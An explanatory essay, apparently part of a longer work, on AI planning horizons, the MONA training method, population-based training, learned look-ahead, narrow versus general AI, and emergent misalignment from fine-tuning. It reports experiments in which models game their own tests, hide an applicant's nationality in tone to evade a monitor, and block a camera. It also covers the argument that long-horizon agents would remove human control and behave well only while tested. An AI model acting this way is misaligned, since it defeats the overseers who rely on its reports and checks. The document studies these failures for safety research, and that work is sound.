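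1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ)

This sum is the *effective horizon*. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. When γ is 0, it is one step, and the system is *myopic* in the strict sense that only the present reward counts.

Unless γ is 0, rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. With γ at 0.9, about a third of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step. Suppose an action loses 1 point now and gains 1,000 points a hundred steps later. With γ at 0.99, the later reward is worth 366 points today, so the action is well worth taking. At 0.9, it is worth less than 0.03 of a point, too little to make up for the loss. But a later reward of a million points would be worth about 27 even at 0.9. A discount therefore makes distant gains unattractive only up to a certain size, and people worry about large gains, such as control over a lot of money or computing power.

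A step also has no fixed duration, so a discount factor alone tells an outsider nothing about hours or weeks.

### Task length and METR's measurements

The best-known figures on AI horizons come from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, and they concern task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed.
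2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed.
4. The *50% time horizon* is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put it at 3 hours and 34 minutes, then in March corrected a statistical mistake that had raised the figures for recent models. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. It warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the latest figure shows only that the model's horizon is too long for these tasks to measure reliably.

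A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, not to how long an agent works alone, as METR's FAQ explains. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The figure also doesn't show that leaving an agent unattended is safe. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that the 50% success rate used to set the horizon is too low for many uses and that the test tasks are unusually clean. METR reports that agents do worse on messier work and that the human times come from contractors who are new to the project.

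An average also doesn't show how much results vary from task to task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Task length has no direct bearing on whether a system is a tool. If a system writes a program that would take a person two days, then gives it to the user to review and install, the user still decides whether to use it. A longer task makes the review harder, since there is more to read, but it doesn't remove that decision.

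### Plans that pay off late

According to the safety argument for short horizons, a system that counts only the next reward would have little reason to acquire money, computing power or influence, because these are seldom rewards in themselves. Getting them takes effort at first, and the benefit comes only when the system uses them. The same is true of winning a person's trust in order to exploit it later.

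*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a short article in *Science*, considers the reverse case of systems with long planning horizons. If an advanced system learns to maximise its reward over a long period and people can withhold that reward, it has a strong incentive to remove their control over the reward if it ever can. The article extends this argument from reinforcement learning to all "long-term planning agents", and proposes that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable ones and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

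A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, the lead author, Michael Cohen, accepted that some agents of this kind would be harmless or even "magnificent". He objected that nobody knows how to build only the harmless ones, and that testing won't distinguish them from the dangerous ones. A test that gives the agent a real chance to escape is too dangerous to run. A fake chance works only until an agent recognises it as fake, because that agent then has a strong reason to behave well during the test. Years of successful tests on weaker agents would therefore be little evidence that the first agent able to recognise the tests is safe.

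Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate people. He argued that an imitator, however capable, will act about as effectively as the person it imitates. This exemption is hard to apply to chatbots, which Cohen called an "unholy hybrid" because developers first train them to imitate human text and then apply reinforcement learning. In 2024 he thought nearly all their strength came from imitation. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning over many steps, which moves chatbots towards the category he wants to ban.

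The definition doesn't give a number for "long" either. Cohen suggested a threshold on training computation to decide which agents are capable enough to forbid. He admitted this was crude, and placed the threshold loosely, somewhere between 10^20-something and 10^30-something operations. Osogami (2025) objects in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that recent agents get much of their planning ability from computation during use, which a training threshold doesn't count. The threshold also measures how capable a system is rather than how far ahead it plans. A regulator would still have to learn from the developer what the system was designed to prefer.

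### MONA: short-sighted training with long-sighted approval

One alternative to banning long-term planners is to train a system that takes long-term considerations into account only where a person has understood and endorsed them. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this called *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

The problem it addresses is *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. MONA is aimed at hacks that take several steps, where an early step that earns nothing prepares for a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages these because it credits each step with everything that follows. It picks the step with the highest value of

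*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for the present step. MONA replaces the later rewards with an opinion:

1. The agent takes a step.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or a model standing in for one, estimates how much the step will help with the rest of the job, without seeing what it leads to. This estimate becomes an approval score, *r*ᴬ.
3. Training adds the approval score to any immediate reward, *r*ᴵ, and adjusts the agent to make *r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ as high as possible for that step.
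4. Whatever the agent earns at later steps has no effect on how training scores this one.

A MONA agent can still learn to carry out a long plan if each step looks useful to the overseer. It gains nothing from a preparatory step whose purpose only the agent could work out. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using a causal diagram. Ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the present state and its two present rewards. One of those rewards is the overseer's approval score, so the agent may still learn to make a bad step look good.

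In the first of three experiments with MONA, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a description of a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the solution. It earned most of its reward for passing its own tests, a small amount for writing correct tests, and none for making them thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. It scored high in training but low on separate, well-made tests. Under MONA, it scored lower in training, but its code did better on the separate tests. The result held across ten runs of each method, though the researchers first had to handicap the model by telling it that it was a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems to have much to learn.

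The second setting was a loan office. The model rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that almost never incurred the penalty but scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher with almost no money left after expenses, whose loan was marked for acceptance in the data, the model wrote of a low ratio of debt to income. For an English teacher with identical finances, it warned that her margin was extremely low. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance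 fell sharply. The MONA model's performance stayed the same, at about the best level possible without knowing the nationality.

In one of the loan experiments, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still concealed it. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began. Pressure from the monitor therefore probably didn't cause the concealment.

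The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the session when it detected a block going in. The agent could score twice by pushing one of the two blocks in front of the camera. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed a single block into the hole, as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of error, it could do the task without blocking the camera at some horizon.

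This suggests that designers can adjust the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version that counts the next *M* rewards in full and ignores all later ones, which avoids the problem that very large gains can outweigh a discount. But a shorter horizon isn't always safer or less effective. In their three-step example, an agent with a horizon of one step happens on the best route and earns 91 points, while an agent with a horizon of two follows the second reward onto another route and ends with −91. A short-sighted agent could also stumble into the first half of a hack and then be close enough to see the second half.

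The method stops working if the approval depends on real results. In a variation on the loan office, the researchers let an unchanging copy of the model finish the job and used its success as the approval score. The model again hid the applicant's nationality in its tone, because the copy could pick up on the tone too. A developer who wants better approval scores will be tempted to base them on real results, and each step in that direction brings back some of the original incentive.

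A MONA agent earns less measured reward than an ordinarily trained agent, almost by definition. In its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved that move in advance, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. With a perfect overseer the method loses nothing, and with an overseer who values each step as an expert would, it does at least as well as the expert. It can therefore exceed human performance, but not by strategies that people can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for present systems, whose mistakes developers can still mostly detect and correct. Another experiment, in which two models bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because the ordinarily trained models never learned to collude.

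A short planning horizon does not address hacks that take a single step. A chatbot that tells a user what he wants to hear gets its reward immediately, and so does a program that stores the expected answers to its tests instead of computing them. The developer also has to choose steps small enough that no single one could do serious harm, which may be difficult when the agent is very capable.

MONA therefore limits the training horizon but not the task length or the running time. It doesn't make an agent into a tool, because the overseer gives approval only during training, and the finished agent acts without asking for it. The overseer supplies the foresight. If the method works, the agent acts on plans that a person would have understood, though no one approves the particular plan it is carrying out.

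### Outer loops that restore a long horizon

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a system trained with the discount factor γ set to 0 can still be non-myopic when a second process selects among the systems being trained.

Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on its choice the step before:

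| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent half a point more than cooperating at the current step, whatever it did last time, but lowers its reward at the next step by a full point. An agent that always defects therefore averages −½ per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. With the discount factor γ set to 0, training should produce an agent that defects. That is the desired outcome here, because cooperation would show that the agent was sacrificing present reward for future reward.

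Agents trained in the ordinary way did defect. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which developers use to tune a system's settings. It trains many agents side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Many of the resulting agents cooperated. No agent's own training counted future reward, but cooperating raised an agent's later rewards, so agents that happened to cooperate scored well and the outer loop copied them. The effect was stronger with larger populations and more frequent copying.

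Two further experiments separated the causes. When the outer loop was a learner that maximised total reward, agents cooperated only if it counted reward over more than one step, as one would expect from a longer horizon. But some agents cooperated with no outer loop at all. With γ at 0, Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, produced agents that cooperated 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. These agents mostly repeated their last choice, so cooperating tended to coincide with having cooperated before, and the method credited the present action with the reward earned by the previous one.

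The researchers tried to fix this by moving each agent to a different copy of the game at every step, so that another agent received the benefits of its cooperation. Cooperation fell to nearly its original level, except with small populations and very frequent copying, where it stayed as high as 20%. The fix did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender. In that simulation, population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but it also changed the simulated users' interests faster and further. Among agents with accuracy above about 60%, population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy.

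These are toy models, and the agent in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that simplicity. A company that trains several recommenders to predict the next click, and keeps the one whose users are still there after three months, is running an outer loop with a three-month horizon. Google's testing of variations on Maps users could work the same way. An inspector would need to know both the discount factor and how the company chose among versions of the system to find the real training horizon.

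### Long plans from a next-word predictor

Language models can reproduce long-term plans even though they are first trained only to predict the next token of existing text. Developers score each prediction separately, and the objective doesn't include the prediction's effects on the world. But the people who wrote the text had plans. If a chess master gave up his queen in a recorded game to force checkmate eight moves later, a model that predicts his moves well has to give up the queen too. A model that continues a general's memoir or a lawyer's strategy paper will reproduce the author's long-term planning in the same way.

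Such a model may select its output only for its resemblance to what a far-sighted person would write, not for its consequences. That difference matters for whether the model has a motive of its own, but much less to anyone affected when a scaffold carries out the plan. In his interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen took some comfort in the imitated plan being no better than a human one. But he allowed that predicting people well may require abilities beyond theirs, which further training towards another goal could bring out.

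A language model can learn to prepare for tokens that come much later, even though it is trained to predict the next one. The model reuses computation from earlier tokens when it predicts later ones, so when training corrects a wrong prediction, it also adjusts the earlier computation that contributed to it.

Researchers have used two main techniques to look for this kind of preparation inside networks. A *probe* is a small program that tests whether a network's internal activity contains a particular piece of information by learning to read it from that activity. In *activation patching*, researchers test whether the network uses that information by replacing part of the activity with activity recorded on a different input and seeing whether the output changes.

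The clearest results come from chess. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, includes a network that suggests a move from the position alone, before the engine searches any continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that the network still represents later moves. Activity on the squares where those moves would take place had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move. In positions with a single best line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and evidence that the network considers several lines of play at once.

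Cruz also found that the look-ahead varied greatly from one position to another, so an inspector could not certify a single depth for the network. The output also does not always follow the look-ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the earlier analyses on "forgotten" puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally and is then overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors (roughly, habits) override look-ahead.

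The usual test of planning in language is a rhyming couplet, because a writer has to think of the rhyme before reaching the end of the line. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku had candidate rhymes active internally before it began the second line, and that suppressing one led it to write a line that built towards a different rhyme. Later results on openly available models are less uniform. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reports evidence of planning across them. Its standard is fairly demanding, because the early representation must both affect the final word and make the words in between lead up to it.

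*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared models from three families (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3) at more than ten sizes. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the break between the lines in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information, so using probes alone would have overstated how many models used a plan. The other models kept referring back to the rhyme word at the end of the first line as they wrote. The result may depend partly on where the researchers looked, since a model that can look back at the rhyme word may not need to store a plan at the line break.

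Planning a rhyme also requires looking only one line ahead. It is less clear how far ahead models can plan without writing anything down, but one measurement suggests not very far. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the 50% time horizon of models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Across 43 benchmarks, frontier models such as GPT-5.5 reached about three minutes of human working time, and the figure has doubled roughly every year since 2019. METR's figure is in hours. The two aren't strictly comparable because the tasks differ, but the gap is large enough to imply that present systems do most of their long planning in text, where somebody could read it. However, the loan experiment suggests that such text may not mean what it appears to mean.

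### Five hundred ten-minute tasks

Once a plan is in text, a scaffold can carry it from one call to the next. Suppose a regulator limits each call to a model to ten minutes, and the model keeps nothing between calls. An operator who wants 83 hours of work can divide the project into 500 ten-minute tasks. At the end of each task, the model writes what it did and what remains to a shared file, which the next call reads first. The project can then run for 83 hours without any call breaking the limit. The operator doesn't have to draw up the list of tasks, because the model can write it as the first task.

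What protects against this at present is mostly unreliability. If each task succeeds 99% of the time, and one uncorrected failure spoils the project, the chance that all 500 succeed is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066

or about two-thirds of 1%. The odds are already even after 69 tasks, which is 11½ hours of work. For an even chance of finishing the whole project, each task would have to succeed 99.86% of the time. METR doesn't report how long a task models can do with even 99% reliability. Measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

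This calculation assumes that nobody catches any errors. If the scaffold checks each task, detects nine failures out of ten, and repeats the failed task once, the failure rate per task falls from 1% to about 0.11%, and the chance of finishing the project rises to 58%. If the check detects every failure, the chance is 95%. Software projects often have such checks, because tests give a clear pass or fail. A negotiation or a political campaign has few, and an early mistake there may be impossible to undo. A ten-minute limit would therefore restrict a system least where errors are easiest to detect, and would restrict it less as operators improved their checks, even if the model stayed the same.

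METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once without speaking to each other. Its typical long task is repairing a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The shared file supplies that knowledge, so a designer who wants to keep horizons short would have to restrict what passes between calls. Zhu and Cai distinguish several things that can persist, including conversation text, a record of past events, a saved task that the system can resume, a learned skill, and a standing permission to act. Wiping the conversation but leaving the saved task would achieve little, and whoever runs the scaffold can restore any of these after they are removed.

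### Which horizons can be measured?

Running time is the easiest of the four to record, since an operator's logs include when an agent started, what it did and when a person stepped in. Osogami proposes basing regulation on running time, measured in actions. A developer would submit a list of the actions its agent may take, the maximum number it may take in a row without human involvement, and evidence that shorter sequences have been safe. The regulator could then raise the limit gradually. Osogami argues that developers can exclude individually dangerous actions, but nobody can check every combination of thousands of harmless ones or observe enough of the world to know when it has reached a dangerous state.

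It is hard to decide what counts as an action. Osogami suggests counting only actions with external effects, but leaves the definition to developers, who might count a command that starts a program with thousands of operations as a single action. Several agents could also work together while each stays within the limit, and he has no solution for cases where they work together by chance. Evidence from shorter sequences is weakest for the danger he most wants to prevent because, as he notes, an agent might behave harmlessly until a date it has chosen.

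Unlike the other limits, a limit on running time can make a system a tool by definition. If the limit is zero, the system can propose actions but can't take any without a person, so a person still makes each decision, however far ahead the system plans. A limit of one action would already permit an airbag, which deploys without a person's decision.

| Horizon | What an inspector would need | Main source of error |
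|---|---|---|
| Training horizon | The developer's training code and records | Selection among versions may add a longer horizon |
| Look-ahead | Access to the network's internal activity, and a new experiment for each behaviour | Information may be present but unused, and the depth varies with the input |
| Task length | Permission to run the model on tasks that people have also done | The longest tasks are too short for the strongest models |
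| Running time | The operator's logs | The count depends on what the developer calls one action |

An outsider can therefore measure task length now, with the gaps that METR describes, and running time if the operator shares its logs. The argument about late rewards, however, concerns the training horizon and look-ahead. For the training horizon, a law could require the developer to disclose its discount factors and how it picks which version to release. Researchers have established look-ahead for particular chess positions and particular rhymes, but they have no method for measuring it across a whole system, so developers don't yet have a figure to disclose.

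## Does competence in only one domain make it a tool?

"Single-domain" can mean that a system was trained on one domain, is competent in only one, or is deployed in only one. A chess engine fits all three. A delivery firm's parcel chatbot fits only the last if it runs on a general-purpose model. If a hospital fine-tunes the same model on medical records, the latest training covers one domain, but the model is still competent in many.

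A system can't misuse a skill it doesn't have, so a limit on ability holds no matter what its users and operators try. A limit on deployment lasts only as long as the operator keeps it, and a persistent user can sometimes get around it. A limit on training is easy to document but is a poor predictor of what the finished system will do.

Even a strict limit on ability doesn't make a system a tool. A share-trading program may be able to do nothing except trade, yet it places orders without asking anybody. The usual argument for single-domain systems is that they are safer because their failures should stay within that domain.

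### The case for specialists

The strongest chess engines beat every human player but can't do anything else, so if one malfunctions, it loses a game. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, can produce in minutes the kind of structure that laboratories often spent months or years determining. When it is wrong, a researcher has an incorrect structure, which an experiment can expose.

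*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that developers could probably train a narrow system to outperform people at nearly any discrete, well-defined task. A society without general AI could still have a specialist system for each such task, though someone might connect enough of them to make something general. The restriction to well-defined tasks excludes a good deal, because training needs a score. In chess the score is the result of the game, and in protein folding it comes from structures that laboratories have already measured, but nobody has a comparable score for running a school.

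Specialists are also easier to test. In the self-published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) argues that the field should move beyond narrow systems but grants that they have strengths. Their error rates can be bounded for a defined kind of input, which regulators in medicine, finance and transport rely on. Engineers can test one in isolation and replace it without redesigning everything around it. On a stable task, a specialist also does more with the same computation. But the error rate applies only to inputs like those in the tests. A program that reads scans from one hospital's machine may do worse when the hospital buys a new machine, even though the program's domain hasn't changed.

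Roman Yampolskiy, a professor at the University of Louisville, argued at the World Knowledge Forum in Seoul in September 2026 that narrow AI is safer because a narrow system usually fails within a limited task, while a general agent can fail in many more ways across different areas (Viet Nam News, 2026). He cited protein folding as a narrow use of AI that brings much of the benefit. He was less impressed by the guardrails on general models, describing many as filters that block certain topics or outputs after the fact. His view implies that deploying a general model in one domain would not provide the protection that a specialized system does.

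Yampolskiy wanted as little regulation of narrow tools as possible because he thought a narrow tool someone chooses to use doesn't harm other people. A bank's model for predicting loan defaults is a counterexample, since the applicant pays the higher interest rate even though the bank chose to use the model. He also said that the main problem begins when a tool becomes an agent, so his position relies on limiting what systems can do as well as what they are good at.

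### How many domains is chemistry?

Two people who agree about everything a system can do may still disagree about how many domains it covers. Chemistry could count as one domain, but it includes balancing equations, predicting what two compounds will form, planning how to make a drug and identifying a substance from the light it absorbs. A program built for one of these tasks usually can't do the others. A licence for a "chemistry model" might cover both a program that balances equations and one that plans the synthesis of a nerve agent.

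Language models raise the opposite problem. Some people have called them narrow because their first and longest stage of training consists of one task, predicting the next token. Aguirre considers this misleading, because predicting text well requires many different abilities. A model needs some mathematics to continue a proof and some programming to continue a bug report. He adds that developers then train these models on feedback from thousands of people about many kinds of work, which broadens them further. Kriuk similarly argues that if a system that translates, summarises and writes code is narrow because it "only does language", then a single domain can include almost anything.

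Aguirre's examples show how hard it is to separate narrow AI from general AI. He classes the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, as they were in early 2025, as narrow. He classes MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and many video games, as general-purpose, alongside GPT-4. Yet Siri could set timers, send messages and give directions, while DeepMind trained a separate copy of MuZero for each game. MuZero's learning method is general, but each trained copy is about as specialised as a chess engine. Numerical measures of generality have the same problem, because someone has to choose which tasks to include.

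### Two definitions that avoid counting

Aguirre defines narrowness by predictability rather than by the number of domains. He separates a system's *scope* (the domains it applies to), *behaviour* (the sorts of things it does) and *results* (its actual outputs). A narrow system's scope and behaviour are predictable, as in ordinary software, though its results may not be. In a general-purpose system, all three can be unpredictable.

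A chess engine is clearly narrow by this standard, because we can predict that it will play chess even though we can't predict all its moves. A language model is not narrow. GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text, but it acquired abilities they hadn't predicted or intended.

This is close to what Yampolskiy wants from a specialist, whose failures should stay within known limits. But much of the chess engine's predictability comes from its interface, which takes in a board position and returns only a legal move. AlphaFold similarly takes in a description of molecules and returns a structure. A chatbot takes in and returns text on any subject, so an inspector can't tell from the interface what it will do, even when the operator intends it only for parcels. The inspector has to predict its scope from training and tests, and can't test every subject.

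Kriuk defines a system as narrow in a given setting if a person outside it has to adapt it whenever the setting calls for different behaviour. If chess organisers introduced a new piece, a programmer would have to add it to the engine and probably retrain the engine, so the engine is narrow on this definition as well.

Kriuk concludes that today's large language models are mostly narrow, because people adapt them to each new use by rewriting prompts, training them further or connecting them to new data. If a shop changes its returns policy, its chatbot will keep quoting the old one until someone updates its instructions. Needing that update makes the chatbot narrow, however many subjects it can discuss. Kriuk treats narrowness as a matter of degree, so a system that needs a hundred such interventions is narrower than one that needs ten.

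The definition is hard to apply to language models, though. When a customer switches to Portuguese, the shop's chatbot switches too, without anyone reconfiguring it. A coding agent that finds a command no longer works can read the manual and use another. Kriuk counts writing a prompt as adaptation by a person, but also counts learning from a prompt's contents as a way for a system to reconfigure itself. So whether a language model is narrow depends on whether one attributes the adaptation to the person who wrote the prompt or to the model that responded to it.

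Four examples show that neither definition identifies tools. The entries are judgements, based on the assumption that engineers retune the trading program whenever the market changes.

| System | Predictable scope and behaviour (Aguirre) | People do the adapting (Kriuk) | A person decides whether to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine that displays its moves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share-trading program | Yes | Yes | No |
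| Chat assistant without tools | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Self-tuning equation solver | Yes | No | Yes |

Kriuk gives the equation solver as an example of a system that is adaptive without being general. It chooses its own step size and method for each equation, but it solves only equations. On Kriuk's definition it is less narrow than a chatbot, although it is essentially a calculator. The trading program is narrow on both definitions and still acts without human approval. People can adapt a system without approving what it does, and vice versa.

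### Domains that lead to other domains

Confining a system's failures to one domain limits the harm only if other domains don't depend on that one. A program that could only find and exploit flaws in software might still gain access to banks, hospitals and power stations, because they all run on software. It would not need to know any medicine to shut down a hospital's records.

Persuasion can similarly reach into other domains through people. A system that could only write convincing messages would not know how to move money or open locked doors, but it might persuade someone who did. The usual remedy of letting a system advise but not act does little here, because the system has its effect through advice. That remedy is more useful in computer security, where a program that only reports a flaw lets the software's owner decide what to do, while the same program connected to a network could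 exploit the flaw at once.

AI research is the third such domain, and the one with the widest potential reach. A system that could only design and train AI models could help build another system with whatever skills it lacked. Part of Tallinn's objection to Karnofsky in 2011 was that people might use a tool to build a different kind of AI. Aguirre regards matching human AI researchers as a critical threshold, after which he expects rapid and probably runaway progress. That forecast is disputable, but the objection to counting domains doesn't depend on it, because even slow progress could allow a specialist in AI research to produce general systems.

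A chess engine has none of this reach, since being better at chess gives nobody much power over anything else. The examples that advocates of narrow AI choose therefore favour their case. Protein-structure prediction is an intermediate case, because its results feed into drug design and other biology, but only after a lot of further work by people and laboratories.

### Narrow training with broad effects

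Developers often adapt a general model to one job by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on a relatively small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. When they then asked it about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, some of its answers were malicious. They called this effect *emergent misalignment*. AI researchers call a model misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what its designers or users want.

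*Nature* published a later version of the study in January 2026. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the journal's regional site, the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to one set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When asked philosophical questions, it suggested that AI should enslave humanity.

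The 20% figure probably overstates how often this happens. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that it comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because those questions had produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

As a control, Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on secure code. It did not become misaligned, so further training on code alone wasn't the cause. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that misalignment also didn't appear when the training examples explained that the insecure code was for educational purposes. The code was still flawed, but supplying it no longer implied a wish to harm the user.

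The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, mathematics and car maintenance, and produced a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from any one field made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example in which a user who needs money quickly asks for ten ideas. A model fine-tuned on bad car maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

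Wang and colleagues found weaker effects when the training was more realistic. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, though they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Models also differ in how much fine-tuning on insecure code changes their behavior outside coding. Schreiber and Goldstein gave models 240 unfinished sentences and compared those fine-tuned on insecure code with those fine-tuned on secure code. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure version wrote about going after the person with a gun. They reproduced the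 effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in each of two training runs, and both models had more than 200 billion parameters.

Model size may matter less when the training data consists of bad advice. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on bad advice, and all of them became misaligned. Insecure code seems to be a relatively weak cause of misalignment, so a developer can't conclude from a test with insecure code that a model will be safe to fine-tune on other data.

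### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model trained to give bad advice about cars could learn the rule "give bad advice" or the rule "give bad advice when the question is about cars". Both fit the training examples equally well, because every example is about cars. The second rule has an extra condition, and training on these examples doesn't reward the model for learning it.

Measurements support this. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Soligo and colleagues that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on risky financial advice. They varied how the size of the training adjustments changed over time, looking for a schedule that would fit the advice just as well without affecting the model's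 other behaviour. No schedule achieved this to any meaningful extent, though they tried it on only one model and one dataset. In most of their wider tests, the more closely a model matched its narrow training examples, the more broadly misaligned it was.

Wang and colleagues argue that "give bad advice" is such an easy rule for a model to pick up because the model can already write as an unpleasant character. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a method that splits a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, to compare features before and after fine-tuning. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective one was especially active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced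 their misalignment.

Their experiments with reinforcement learning support the same conclusion. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and the model became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes called itself a "bad boy" or a similar character. A grader's score carries far less information than a written answer, so it could hardly have taught the model a whole character from scratch.

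Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features in one million web documents of the kind models are first trained on. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening individual features in four open models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Losing good habits also seems to contribute. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning also weakens some features, and that restoring certain ones makes a misaligned model behave more normally.

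Zhang and colleagues caution that talk of personas may describe a high-level correlation more than a mechanism. The experiments that strengthen and weaken features show more than correlation, because they change what the model does. But "villain" is a human label for a pattern of activity, and that pattern may include things the label leaves out.

### Can developers keep the change narrow?

Behaviour fine-tuned under one set of instructions doesn't always spread to others. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case at OpenAI where it did. Training had rewarded a chatbot for metaphors about creatures when its instructions told it to be nerdy, and the chatbot then mentioned goblins in conversations where they didn't belong. To measure such spread, Zhao and colleagues subtracted a behaviour's average rate under other instructions from its rate under the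 training instructions. A model that mentions goblins in 95% of replies under its training instructions and 30% under others has a narrowness of 65 points.

Researchers fine-tuned 120 models, each to show one of four behaviours under one of 15 sets of instructions. The behaviour tended to spread further when the instructions brought out something close to the model's usual assistant character. Distance from that character correlated with narrowness at 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other. Their explanation is that training under ordinary instructions changes a character the model uses everywhere, while training under unusual instructions changes one it seldom uses. If so, a firm that fine-tunes a model under a standard "helpful assistant" instruction would be training it in the conditions where side effects spread furthest. The experiments varied instructions more than subject matter,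 so they are only indirect evidence of how behaviour spreads from one domain to another.

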